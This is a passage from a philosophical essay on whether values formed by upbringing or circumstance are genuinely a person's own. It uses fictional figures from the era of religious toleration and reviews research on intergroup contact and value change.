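Étienne has reached only the first of Hume's stages. He keeps to the convention out of self-interest and feels no sympathy for the people it protects. But he learned his hostility from priests, neighbours and the war that killed his brother, so the truce isn't holding down a natural self. The hostility may well be his own if he would hear a Huguenot out and try to reply, but it is less his own if he has only ever repeated the priest's answers and refuses to consider any others.

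Thomas's tolerance grew out of dealings with Samuel, who was roughly his equal in business. It began with interest and ended with concern for Samuel's congregation. The tolerance is his own, although he can't say what changed his mind. Westlund requires a willingness to respond to challenges, not eloquence, and Thomas showed that willingness when he defended the chapel in front of his own parish. He has never had to defend his view of Catholics to a Catholic, and by keeping them out of public life he makes it less likely that he ever will.

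Hannah's case is the easiest for this view. She had no earlier values for her parents to push aside, and they also gave her the skills she would use to question their teaching. She also grew up at Samuel's table, so she heard about bishops from people on both sides of the dispute. A girl whose parents raised her to hate Presbyterians, and never let her meet one, would also have no earlier values to go back to, but she could hardly call the hatred her own until she had let someone like Samuel respond to it.

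## The view that a value counts if there is good reason for it

Suppose a girl whose parents raised her to hate Presbyterians finally hears Samuel out, answers each of his points, and still approves of her hatred after thinking it over. By the standards of Frankfurt, Christman and Westlund, the hatred could now be her own. Yet many people would say something is wrong with it, because there is no good reason to hate Presbyterians.

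Philosophers who hold the fifth view take this reaction seriously. Some judge the value, and think it counts if there is good reason for it. Others judge the person, and ask whether she can recognise good reasons and act on them. Neither group thinks it matters much who first held the value, or why.

### The dictator's son

The American philosopher Susan Wolf judges the person. In a 1987 essay, quoted at length in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010), she imagined JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. His father gives him a special education and lets him watch the business of government. JoJo admires his father and grows up to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes.

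JoJo meets the conditions that Frankfurt and Watson set, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because she thinks his values are mistaken and that, after such a childhood, he can't correct them. She doesn't object that he never chose his deepest values, since nobody does. Criminal courts ask whether a defendant knew what he was doing and knew that it was wrong. Wolf adds a similar condition, that a person's deepest self must be sane, or able to tell right from wrong.

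She developed this into what she calls the Reason View in her 1990 book *Freedom Within Reason*. Russell (2024) explains in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"* that, on this view, people are responsible if they have the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. They must be able to recognise the right thing, and nothing must prevent them from doing it. A professor who watches television when she ought to be marking papers is to blame because she could have marked them. But a swimmer who rescues a drowning child deserves praise even if she could not have brought herself to swim away. Wolf asks why anyone would want the ability to act against good reasons as well as with them.

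Frankfurt has to treat Hannah and the woman in the closed sect alike, but Wolf can distinguish them. Hannah's inability to close a chapel does her no harm, because it keeps her doing what she has good reason to do. The other woman's inability to question an elder stops her from finding out whether she has good reason to obey.

Few philosophers accept that praise and blame have such different conditions. Russell quotes Watson as saying that Wolf and Dana Nelkin were the only ones he knew of. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid discussed an old saying that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid thought that this saying, taken literally, praised Cato's constitution rather than Cato himself.

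Wolf also relied on readers to agree that JoJo isn't responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker tested this on three groups of 30 students, who rated his blameworthiness from 1 to 7. Students who learned nothing about his childhood gave him an average of 5.8. Those who read about his upbringing, in a country cut off from the world, gave him 4.77, and none of them thought he was entirely free of blame. The third group read a version in which JoJo spends a year abroad at 21 and sees leaders who treat their subjects well. They gave him 4.93, which was not significantly different from the second group's rating. The students evidently thought that a bad upbringing lessens blame but doesn't remove it. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that JoJo is ignorant, and that not knowing something doesn't prove he is unable to know it. They add that an action may be more or less a person's own.

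Wolf's test also raises the question of who decides which deep selves are sane. According to *Commentary on "Sanity and Irresponsibility"*, a critic called Wilson rejects the test because it assumes a particular theory of right and wrong, and would rather ask whether a person reasons well in practical matters. In the wars of religion, for example, Étienne's priest could say that the Huguenots had lost the ability to recognise the truth, and offer their heresy as proof. Wolf can reply that a test may be correct even if people misuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she doesn't think of values as "things" that some special faculty detects, so the ability she has in mind may be fairly ordinary, such as noticing what torture does to people and caring about it. But her test gives little help when neighbours who are all sane by ordinary standards disagree about what is good.

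### Contentment with too little

Philosophers who write about poverty more often judge the value itself. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had too little food and no reliable clean water. Before a government programme came to their villages, they seem not to have felt angry about this or thought of themselves as malnourished. Elster would explain their contentment by their narrow options, but Nussbaum was more concerned with what they were content with. She listed things that every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and having some control over their surroundings. She thinks a government should make these available even to people who have learned not to want them.

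Nussbaum argues that governments should make sure people are able to do certain things, but leave them free not to do them. Someone with plenty of food, for example, can still choose to fast. This is her reply to the worry that the view would let governments overrule the poor.

Serene Khader distinguishes whether a preference is good from whether it is the person's own. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she examines preferences that are bad for a person's basic wellbeing, that formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that the person would probably give up in better conditions. She argues that people with such preferences can still be autonomous. For example, a woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may understand exactly what would happen if she didn't. Khader therefore wants aid workers to question the preference but consult the woman, who may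 have good reasons that they haven't noticed. If she is right, a preference can be a person's own and still be a poor guide to what others should do for her.

### What makes tolerance worth having

Forst thinks toleration is good only when independent reasons support it. A councillor who ignores a rich landlord beating his servants tolerates something he thinks is wrong, just as Ruth does when she leaves the Catholics alone, but the councillor has no good reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers, including Peter Balint and Chandran Kukathas, disagree with Forst and treat toleration as a value in its own right. They would have to explain what is valuable about the councillor's restraint.

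Forst's position seems to imply that morality can require a person to accept a wrong. This problem arises if Ruth thinks it is morally wrong to mislead people about God, but also that she is morally required to let her neighbours do it. Forst answers that some moral reasons are of a higher order and limit how people may act on the others.

Pierre Bayle offered a reason of this higher kind in 1686. He was a Huguenot refugee in Rotterdam whose brother had died in a French prison the year before. He argued that every sincere person, of any faith or none, can recognise duties of respect and reciprocity, and that religious truths can't override these duties because believers hold those truths on personal faith. If certainty allowed Catholics to use force, it would also allow Protestants to use it. Bayle didn't rely on the claim that force never changes what people believe, because he knew Augustine's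 arguments for force too well.

Bayle had a powerful personal motive for wanting this to be true, but that doesn't make his argument worse, and someone who has never suffered for their religion can assess it. Étienne could resist the argument only by claiming that he has more than faith to go on, and he would then have to say what else he has.

### Do people find good values in the "true self"?

Ordinary people seem to link what is good with what is genuinely one's own. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people who had changed for better or worse, such as a deadbeat father who became a loving one, and asked participants which part of the person was responsible: the "true self" (the deepest and most essential aspect of the person's being), the "surface self" (the things the person had learned from society or others), or neither. Participants were more likely to choose the true self when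 they thought the change was good.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad ones and 1.46 of four neutral ones, such as a changed preference between cats and dogs. One story, about ethnic minorities, is fairly close in subject to religious tolerance. When the change was for the better, 269 people chose the true self and 130 the surface self. When it was for the worse, 220 chose the true self and 168 the surface self. So people were more likely to dismiss a bad change as superficial than a good one, but they didn't always do so.

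The second experiment showed that participants relied on their own values when rating, on a nine-point scale, how much a change came from someone's true self. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as a sexist becoming an egalitarian, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as an atheist becoming religious. Conservatives gave an average of 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones.

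People also use the word "values" in this way. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014), Newman, De Freitas and Knobe gave 54 students one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate, acts on the feeling and wishes he didn't have it. In the other, he believes in favouring his own race but feels drawn towards equality and wishes he didn't. Frankfurt and Watson would say Jim doesn't value what he is drawn to in either story. The students were much more inclined to say that the second Jim valued equality than that the first valued discrimination (4.41 against 6.63, on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement). Their beliefs about his true self statistically accounted for much of the difference.

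A supporter of the fifth view might take all this as evidence that the view captures what people mean by a genuine value. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman instead conclude in *The True Self* that the true self is a fiction, because what people find in it depends on their own values and because no evidence can count against it. Someone can be wretched and dishonest all his life, and observers will still say that he is good deep down. People also think that universities and rock bands remain more fully themselves when they improve than when they get worse.

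The disagreement between liberals and conservatives supports Strohminger and colleagues, since the two groups can't both be detecting what one person is really like. Étienne might be sure that every Huguenot is a Catholic deep down, and that a king who forces Huguenots to attend Mass is helping them be themselves. So the feeling that good values are more truly a person's own is poor evidence that they are. The wording of the first experiment is also a problem, because participants had to treat what is deep and what someone learned from others as alternatives, although Hannah's tolerance may be both. But none of this refutes the claim that there is good reason to treat minorities well, since that claim doesn't depend on anyone having a true self.

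### Does it matter that we would have believed otherwise?

Genealogical debunking is an argument that the way a belief or value arose removes our reason to trust it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained committed to equality, was uneasy about how well his convictions matched his upbringing. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he imagined identical twins who are separated at birth and become a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. When they meet as adults, each can answer the other's arguments, but each then realises that she would almost certainly have had her sister's religion if she had grown up in her sister's home.

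Cohen's puzzle runs roughly as follows:

1. It isn't rational to hold a belief if your grounds for it are no better than other people's grounds for a rival belief.
2. Many people can see that they hold their deepest convictions because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds than those who disagree.
3. So these people are irrational to keep their convictions.
4. But it is hard to believe that so many thoughtful people are irrational in this way.

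The first two claims lead to the third, which conflicts with the fourth. Cohen did not claim to know which to give up.

Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubted that facts about upbringing do much to undermine a belief by themselves. People also owe their belief that the earth goes round the sun to their upbringing. Such a fact should worry someone if it shows that the source was unreliable, or if it draws attention to equally careful people who disagree. In Cohen's example, the Presbyterian twin should probably be troubled by her sister's disagreement, but she would have the same reason to be troubled if both had chosen their religions at forty.

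If White is right, the fact that Hannah would have hated heretics if Étienne's family had raised her doesn't settle her case. We also have to ask whether she has better grounds for tolerance than she would have had for hating heretics. She may, since she can cite Bayle's argument and what persecution did to France. If so, Cohen's second claim is false of her tolerance, although it may be true of her opinion about bishops.

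### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses the evolution of human motives to argue against realism about value, the theory that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. Her first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Most people think, for example, that they should return favours and care for their children, and animals inclined to do the opposite would have left few descendants. Selection produced these opinions indirectly, through simpler tendencies, some of which we seem to share with chimpanzees. If people had evolved to behave like lions or bees, their judgments would have been very different.

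Realists must then say whether these evolutionary pressures are related to the independent truths about value. If they aren't, trusting our values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine our course. We might arrive, but only by luck. Street argues that careful reflection wouldn't solve the problem, because people can only test some of their values against others, and evolution has influenced those too.

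Suppose instead that there is a relation, because our ancestors survived better if they could perceive what was truly good. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a better one is simpler because it doesn't need independent truths about value. Valuing one's children led people to protect them, which helped the children survive whether or not the value judgment was true, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

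Street admits that the argument depends on the evolutionary story being roughly right. She concludes that realism is false, because if it were true, most of our values could be correct only by an incredible coincidence. She doesn't conclude that our values are worthless.

Since she counts culture and history among the other influences on values, we can ask a similar question about the wars of religion. Exhaustion pushed people towards whatever would stop the fighting. If that pressure had nothing to do with how people ought to treat heretics, they reached the right answer by luck.

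### Histories that support a value

Learning about a value's origin can also give us more confidence in it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small community in which each person sometimes sees what others can't, such as a predator behind a hill. To share what they know, they need one another to be accurate and sincere. But nobody could rely on people who were sincere only when it suited them. The community does better if people value truthfulness for its own sake, and they can still value it that way after learning this story. Matthieu Queloz, in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), defended this method more generally and found it in other accounts, including Hume's account of justice.

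A similar explanation works for tolerance. A divided town needs people who will leave the other church alone even when they could close it without being punished. If everyone kept recalculating whether tolerance was in their interest, the weaker side would sensibly start collecting weapons, as the Huguenots did. The need for peace can therefore explain why it is useful for some people to value tolerance for its own sake. Hannah could find this explanation reassuring. Étienne would be less reassured to learn that his priest encouraged hatred of the Huguenots mainly to keep the parish obedient.

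However, people in 1600 could have told the same kind of story about religious unity, which most of them thought a peaceful kingdom needed. They were wrong, but it took experience to show this. Louis XIV's soldiers forced Huguenots to convert, but converts went on worshipping as Protestants in secret. More than 100,000 Huguenots fled the country, and in 1702 those in the Cévennes rebelled. People who concluded that coercion is harmful and makes hypocrites were responding to real events. If force had quickly produced sincere Catholics, fewer of them would have changed their minds. This answers the question about luck better than any general claim that people can perceive what is good, because it shows how the truth could have influenced them.

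This is only part of an answer, though. Many French Catholics looked at the same wars and concluded that a country with two religions was dangerous. And someone who opposes coercion only because it is expensive has no objection once it no longer is. The facts about persecution lead people to tolerance only if they also care what happens to heretics or accept something like Bayle's demand for reciprocity, and the wars don't prove that they should. Dewey would add that people may come to care as they see the results.

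### When power teaches people to accept it

In essays collected in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams also argued that people's acceptance of a government's justification for its power doesn't count if that same power produced their acceptance. If a king's schools teach his subjects that kings are always right, he can't cite their belief as evidence that his rule is legitimate.

Suppose Samuel, a Dissenter, says it is proper for Anglicans to hold every public office, and that Dissenters should tolerate this and be grateful. Under Forst's permission conception, this is what the majority asks of a minority. Samuel believes it because the law closed the universities to him, magistrates fined his father for preaching, and he learned young that complaining made things worse. His acceptance therefore fails Williams's test, and Parliament can't use it to defend the restrictions. By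 Forst's definition, he may only be enduring them.

Samuel also doesn't interfere with the Anglican church, and here the test may give a different result. He could believe that nobody should force Anglicans to worship differently, and sincerely say that he wouldn't do so if Dissenters controlled Parliament. If that conviction comes from his own reading of the Gospels, or from what persecution did to his father, the majority's power didn't produce it in the sense Williams had in mind. Even if persecution taught him that persecution is wrong, his persecutors didn't want to teach him that.

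States influence nearly everyone's education, so it can be hard to say what produced a belief. A sensible way to apply the test is to ask whether people would keep their belief once they understood how they got it and who gains from it. Hannah's tolerance does well by this standard. She grew up under the Toleration Act, but the act restrains her own church for the benefit of others, so she has little reason to suspect that the powerful taught her tolerance to keep her subordinate.

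The test only removes Samuel's agreement from the case for the restrictions, so Parliament needs some other reason for them. It doesn't show that his belief about public office is false, or even that it isn't his.

### Can a good value belong to someone else?

Realists can say that JoJo is wrong about cruelty, even if nothing in his own outlook could lead him to see it. To answer Street, they have to explain how people came to know truths about value. The Israeli philosopher David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, natural selection pushed our ancestors towards some true values by pushing them towards survival, although none of them perceived any truth about value. A realist could make the same argument about peace and the wars of religion. Critics object that this assumes a value judgment to defend value judgments. But Street's point about reflection is that nobody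 can test a value without relying on other values, so the realist's assumption is not obviously a worse place to start.

Antirealists think that what is valuable depends in some way on people's attitudes, but they can still say that a person is mistaken. Street describes a version on which people have reason to do whatever they would judge they had reason to do if all their judgments were consistent after reflection. Étienne would then be wrong to support persecution if he cares about sincere faith and would oppose force once he learned that it makes people lie. There is no coincidence to explain, because the truth about his reasons depends on his own outlook. However, a perfectly consistent JoJo who would remain cruel after every possible reflection would be making no mistake about his own reasons. Antirealists can still condemn him and help overthrow him for reasons of their own.

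Neither side has yet shown that a good value is a person's own. Critics of the fifth view object that being good doesn't make a value someone's own. In Mele's example, manipulators turn a rascally boy named Mike into a kind one. His values are better than before, but it would be odd to call them more truly his. Conversely, a man may hold a cruel value that he formed with care and has defended for forty years. Letting him disown it just because it is bad would excuse him too easily.

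Wolf can be partly defended, since she was mainly explaining when people deserve praise or blame, and her test concerns a person's abilities as well as the quality of their values. Watson replied to her, as Russell describes, by distinguishing between holding someone accountable and attributing conduct to them as an expression of what they are like. This seems the best way to divide the question. It may be unfair to punish JoJo as severely as a man who had a better start, but his cruelty still shows what he cares about.

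So the merit of a value bears mainly on its authority. It explains why a town council should ignore a careful bigot's contempt but protect a tolerance its citizens acquired by accident. Whether the bigot's contempt is his own depends on other things, such as how he formed it and what he now thinks of it. The council can make this distinction without first settling the dispute between realists and antirealists.

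### What each of the three has reason to value

Étienne has good reason to leave the Huguenots alone, but he doesn't see it and acts from fear. Little supports his hostility except beliefs about hell that he couldn't justify to anyone who didn't share them. If he can weigh Bayle's kind of argument but refuses to, he is to blame in the same way as Rose. If his priests have left him unable to consider it, he is closer to JoJo and deserves less blame. In both cases, the king should give no weight to Étienne's wish to see the meeting house burn, but a good deal to his wish for peace.

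Thomas has good reason to defend Samuel's chapel, though perhaps not the reason that first moved him. Samuel's honesty about a debt is a reason to trust him, but not much of a reason for religious freedom, because the congregation should be able to worship even if Samuel had run from his creditors. By the time Thomas speaks up for people he has never traded with, he seems to be responding to a better reason, whether or not he can put it into words. The same reasons apply to Catholics. In 1689 he could at least point to the army that James II was raising as a reason to exclude them, but that doesn't justify excluding every Catholic from public life permanently.

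Hannah believes that decent people don't interfere with other people's worship, and there is good reason to believe it. Her tolerance is no worse for having begun in exhaustion and fear of France, or because she could not have grown up otherwise in that family. If the same parents had raised her to hate Presbyterians, the hatred might still have been hers, but no one else would have owed it respect, however wholeheartedly she held it.

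## Whether contact between groups changes values or only conduct

Thomas went into business with a Presbyterian because the war left him little choice, and ten years later he was defending the man's chapel. Writers on toleration disagree about how often conduct turns into conviction like this. Rawls expects it of many people who live under a fair truce, Dees thinks it also takes luck and some trust, and Leibo and colleagues doubt that a peaceful society needs it. The shipowners of Bristol can no longer be interviewed, but researchers have randomly assigned Christians and Muslims to shared football teams and classrooms and measured what changed.

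### Obeying, belonging and being convinced

Social pressure can change only what people say and do, or it can also change what they believe and value. In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, the psychologist Herbert Kelman (1958) distinguished three processes. People comply when they go along with others to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. They identify when they adopt an opinion because it is part of a relationship they care about, such as one with a friend or a congregation. They internalize an opinion when its content convinces them because it fits values they already have.

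He tested this on Black college freshmen in 1954, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. They heard a recording of a man arguing that some private Black colleges should stay all-Black even if segregation ended. Some students believed he controlled money their college depended on, others that he was a leading student politician, and others that he was an expert on the subject. The students then filled in a signed questionnaire that the speaker would see, an anonymous one straight afterwards, and another anonymous one a week or more later. Those who believed he controlled the money agreed with him mainly when he would see their answers. Those who believed he was a student leader agreed in private too, but his influence faded once they were no longer thinking about him, whereas the expert's influence lasted.

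People who merely comply will behave differently when nobody is watching, and people who identify with others will change when the relationship ends or they stop thinking about it. Étienne only complies, because he fears the king. Thomas may only have identified with Samuel at first. One test is whether he would still have defended the chapel after a bitter quarrel with Samuel.

The self-determination theory of psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which they summarised in *American Psychologist* in 2000, uses a finer scale. It runs from external motives, which depend on reward and punishment, to integrated ones, which fit with everything else a person cares about. Applied to tolerance, the scale suggests the following signs.

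| Motive | Why he leaves the other church alone | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| External | A magistrate would fine him | He stops when the magistrate leaves town |
| Introjected | He would feel ashamed of himself | He holds back even in private, but is relieved to find an excuse not to |
| Identified | He thinks religious freedom is important | He gives something up for it when nobody is pressing him to |
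| Integrated | It fits with his other values and his idea of himself | He extends it to groups that nobody taught him to tolerate |

"Identified" here means that a man identifies with the goal, whereas Kelman meant identifying with other people. A man with an identified or integrated motive holds tolerance as a value. An introjected motive is harder to classify. It resembles the guilt that Hannah's cousin would feel about closing the chapel.

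To use any of these signs, an observer has to see what people do when the pressure, the company or the circumstances change. Rawls's question about a group that becomes dominant also concerns what people do when their circumstances change.

### Teammates and strangers

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice when their members meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of the authorities. Psychologists call this the contact hypothesis. Surveys can't test it very well, because prejudiced people may avoid the other group. Experiments that randomly assign who meets whom don't have this problem.

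Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, studied Christians who had fled when the Islamic State (ISIS) captured their towns in 2014. Many believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. She invited amateur Christian football teams in two cities to play in two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players. She randomly chose which teams got Muslims who had also fled ISIS and which got fellow Christians. Forty-two teams took part, and she had results for 183 to 459 Christian players, depending on the measure.

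Within football, having Muslim teammates made a large difference. Christians on mixed teams were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, when its rules no longer applied, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims every week. The last figure partly reflects convenience, since mixed teams already had Muslims to train with, but 15% of mixed teams also recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

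Mousa found no detectable effect on behaviour off the field. All the players could go to a mixed dinner with dancing, or use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, 40 minutes' drive away. They could also give their $1 survey payment to a charity serving both religions instead of a Christian one. Christians from mixed teams weren't detectably more likely to do any of these things. They also weren't detectably more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, or less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered. However, they scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on a measure of national unity, mainly because more of them thought Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary.

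This looks like identification in Kelman's sense, because the players' new conduct was tied to their relationship with their team and league. It extended to Muslims on other teams, but not to Muslims in general. However, an exploratory analysis suggests that players whose mixed team reached the final behaved more tolerantly towards Muslim strangers, so it may take an exceptionally good experience to change how people see a whole group.

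However, a tolerant Christian may not want to eat in Mosul, and Ruth would give her dollar to her own church too. The off-field measures tested whether players had become friendlier towards Muslims in general. To learn whether they had come to value tolerance, we would need to know, for example, whether they would object if a Christian militia closed a mosque.

### Fairer conduct, unchanged opinions

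In Kaduna, Nigeria, riots between Christians and Muslims killed more than a thousand people in 2000, and the two groups now live mostly on opposite sides of a river. For *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Scacco and Warren (2018) randomly sampled 849 men aged 18 to 25 from the city's poor, riot-prone neighbourhoods. They offered 549 of them a free computer course and kept the other 300 as a comparison group. About a third of the students joined classes of their own religion, and the rest joined mixed ones. Each student shared a laptop with the same partner for sixteen weeks. The researchers did not tell students or teachers the study's main purpose.

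Four to six weeks after the course, men from the mixed classes were as likely as the others to agree that people of the other religion were arrogant, ungrateful or fanatical. They didn't report more empathy or a better understanding of the other group's customs either. The sample was large enough that an effect of the size found in earlier studies would very probably have shown up.

The results for their conduct were different. Each man played ten rounds of a game in which he divided 100 naira, about 50 US cents, between himself and another participant. He knew only the other man's first name, which in Kaduna reveals his religion, and, in some rounds, whether he was a classmate. The table gives the average amounts in naira (the gaps were calculated from unrounded figures).

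| | Gave to own religion | Gave to other religion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 25.7 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Class of own religion | 31.6 | 26.2 | 5.4 |
| Mixed class | 29.9 | 28.3 | 1.7 |

Men from the mixed classes discriminated far less than men from the single-religion classes, but about as much as men who had never taken the course. So sixteen weeks in a single-religion class made men favour their own religion more, and the mixed classes prevented that increase but didn't lower discrimination below its usual level. Students from both types of class gave more to people of the other religion than men who hadn't taken the course did, perhaps because getting a free course had put them in a generous mood.

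In a second game, a man could destroy another participant's 50-naira notes and receive 10 naira for each. This is closer to a test of tolerance, because it tests whether people refrain from harming others when they could profit from it. Players destroyed something in two-thirds of the rounds. They discriminated only slightly by religion, and the mixed classes roughly cancelled even that discrimination, though the evidence for this is weak.

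Scacco and Warren also looked separately at how the men treated strangers. In the first game, a mixed class cut discrimination by about 70% over all rounds but by only half in rounds with strangers, where the reduction was no longer statistically significant. Among Christians, the reduction in rounds with strangers was still large and significant. In the second game, mixed classes did not meaningfully reduce discrimination against strangers overall.

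Perhaps the men's opinions would have caught up with their conduct later. Or perhaps they had learned a norm by watching teachers and classmates treat everyone fairly. Fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation, because they played privately at home and the other man had no chance to retaliate. But people can follow a norm in private too. To apply Bicchieri's test, we would have to see what these men did once they expected everyone around them to discriminate, as they might during the next riot.

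Unchanged opinions don't show that the men failed to become tolerant. A Christian who still disapproves of Islam but won't destroy a Muslim's money is nearer to tolerance than one who simply comes to like Muslims. (Calling a whole religion lazy or ungrateful is still not the sort of objection that tolerance should preserve.)

### Tolerance towards people they never met

Pakistani pilgrims show almost the reverse pattern. The Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, brings together more than two million Muslims from over a hundred countries. Pakistan allocates most of the government's share of visas by lottery, so losing applicants make a good comparison group. Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009), in *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, surveyed about 1,600 Sunni applicants five to eight months after the Hajj of January 2006.

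The pilgrims had become more observant. For example, the Hajj increased regular prayer in the mosque by 26%. They also thought better of people from other countries and of other Muslim sects. Only Muslims may enter Mecca, yet pilgrims also became more tolerant of people of other religions. They were 22% more likely to say that people of different religions are equal, and 11% more likely to say that they can live in harmony. Few applicants openly condemned Osama bin Laden's goals, but pilgrims were almost twice as likely to do so. They were also less likely to think that the state should enforce religious rules.

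That last answer comes closer to tolerance than anything in the Iraqi or Nigerian results. Like Ruth, the pilgrims took their own religion seriously and were more willing to leave others free, whereas indifferent people stop caring about doctrine.

But these are stated values, and Clingingsmith and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the Hajj affects what pilgrims do. A pilgrim might simply have learned how a returned pilgrim ought to talk, although the survey found no major change in pilgrims' social role at home. The Hajj also involves much more than meeting foreigners, since most of the pilgrims spent about 40 days in worship. Still, some evidence suggests that the meetings mattered. Some of the gains in tolerance were larger among people who travelled in small groups and so probably met a wider range of strangers. Pilgrims' opinion of Indonesians, the foreigners they were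 most likely to see apart from Saudis, also improved the most.

### How much contact usually achieves

In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp published a review of 515 studies that became the standard evidence for the contact hypothesis. Contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, equivalent to a shift of about 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. People seemed to become less prejudiced toward the whole group, not only the members they had met. Allport's conditions appeared to help, but contact also reduced prejudice without them.

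Few of those studies were experiments. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) included only the 27 studies that had assigned people at random and measured the results after a delay. The average effect was still 0.39 standard deviations, but it was only 0.016 in the three studies whose researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance. Without such a plan, researchers can emphasise the measures that worked and leave out the rest, often unintentionally.

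The economist Matt Lowe's review *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) therefore included only experiments that researchers had registered before analysing the results, and only the outcomes they had named as most important. He found 41 such experiments, including the Iraqi and Nigerian ones, with nearly 40,000 participants. The average effect of contact itself was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people answering "yes" to an evenly divided yes-or-no question from 50% to 54%. The effect was no larger when face-to-face contact met all four of Allport's conditions. Lowe still expects about three-quarters of future programmes to have a positive effect, and thinks cheap ones are worth running.

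Contact generally has less effect on how people treat members of the other group they haven't met. Where researchers measured both, the effects on people's treatment of the whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects that included the people they had met. In one Indian experiment, Hindus worked for six days with either the same Muslim or a different Muslim each day. Having a single partner was better for forming ties, while having a series of partners did more to change beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how the Hindus treated Muslims in general.

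People may have good reason not to generalise from one member of a group to the rest. Thomas had strong evidence that Samuel was honest, but only weak evidence about several hundred thousand other Dissenters. Rea's *Overcoming differences could depend on these values* reports surveys in Lebanon and Morocco which found that people's willingness to live near another group depended much more on whether they thought its members cared about fairness and avoiding harm than on whether the group shared their beliefs about God.

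The pattern from Kaduna is less typical across the experiments, where effects on observed behaviour and on choices about real money were, if anything, slightly smaller than effects on survey answers. Some participants presumably tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. So we shouldn't assume that contact usually improves conduct first and attitudes later.

Long and friendly contact can also fail. In Afghanistan, local people trained beside migrants for more than three hundred hours with no detectable change in how they thought of migrants or behaved towards them. *Intergroup Contact*, from the Berlin social science centre WZB, describes a 2025 study that brought Syrian refugees and Lebanese youths together. According to Lowe, two weeks after the twelve-week programme, those from mixed classes were less prejudiced but five points less likely to attend an event about the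 other group's culture. The researchers suggest that the participants may have had enough contact for the time being.

Most of these programmes treat individuals, then send them home to neighbours who haven't changed. Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, tested a programme for whole communities in a part of Nigeria where farmers and herders were fighting. Over 18 months, ten communities formed mixed committees to spend $27,000 on projects such as wells, held public meetings and received help with mediation. Five others did not. People in the ten communities later reported better attitudes and felt safer, and herders visited the farmers' markets more often. Most residents had never served on a committee, so the programme probably changed what people expected of one another. This is closer to the Bristol case, where Thomas's neighbours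 were getting used to Dissenters at the same time as he was. But it would be a change in norms, and residents might abandon their new conduct if the expectations changed back.

### Do adults change their values at all?

If adults' values hardly ever changed, we would have to explain Thomas's tolerance as a habit or a norm. Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, think values are stable by default. People remember events that fit their values, reinterpret those that don't, and seldom question values they take for granted. But their surroundings can change their values by two routes.

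The automatic route needs little awareness. Something in a person's surroundings brings a value to mind, and the person uses it to interpret what is happening. For example, Chinese participants who were fluent in English gave more weight to individualistic values when they answered a questionnaire in English than in Chinese. The effect of a single cue soon wears off, but if someone moves abroad and meets such cues every day, the new value may slowly become the one they habitually use.

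People on the effortful route think about a value and revise it. In several experiments, asking people to give reasons for their values changed how important they rated those values, unless they already had good reasons in mind. Hannah's tolerance could change in this way if she had never wondered what justified it. Bardi and Goodwin doubt that direct persuasion causes most changes in values, because people who notice an attempt to change their values tend to resist it.

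Conduct can change values in two ways. A Christian who spends months treating his Muslim partner fairly may conclude from his own behaviour that he cares about fairness. He may also notice that his behaviour conflicts with his contempt for Muslims, and give up the contempt to be consistent. So someone who begins by complying can come to hold the value, though he has to act on it often enough for the change to last.

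Ordinary life seems to work in much the same way. In a two-year study of the general population in Australia, people's values changed more if they had been through more life-changing events, and the number of events mattered more than age. Thomas's war, lost ship and new partner would count as several such events. However, the study measured values by questionnaire, and Bardi and Goodwin define a change in values as a change in how people rate or rank them. They therefore describe a change in stated values, which may or may not come with a change in conduct.

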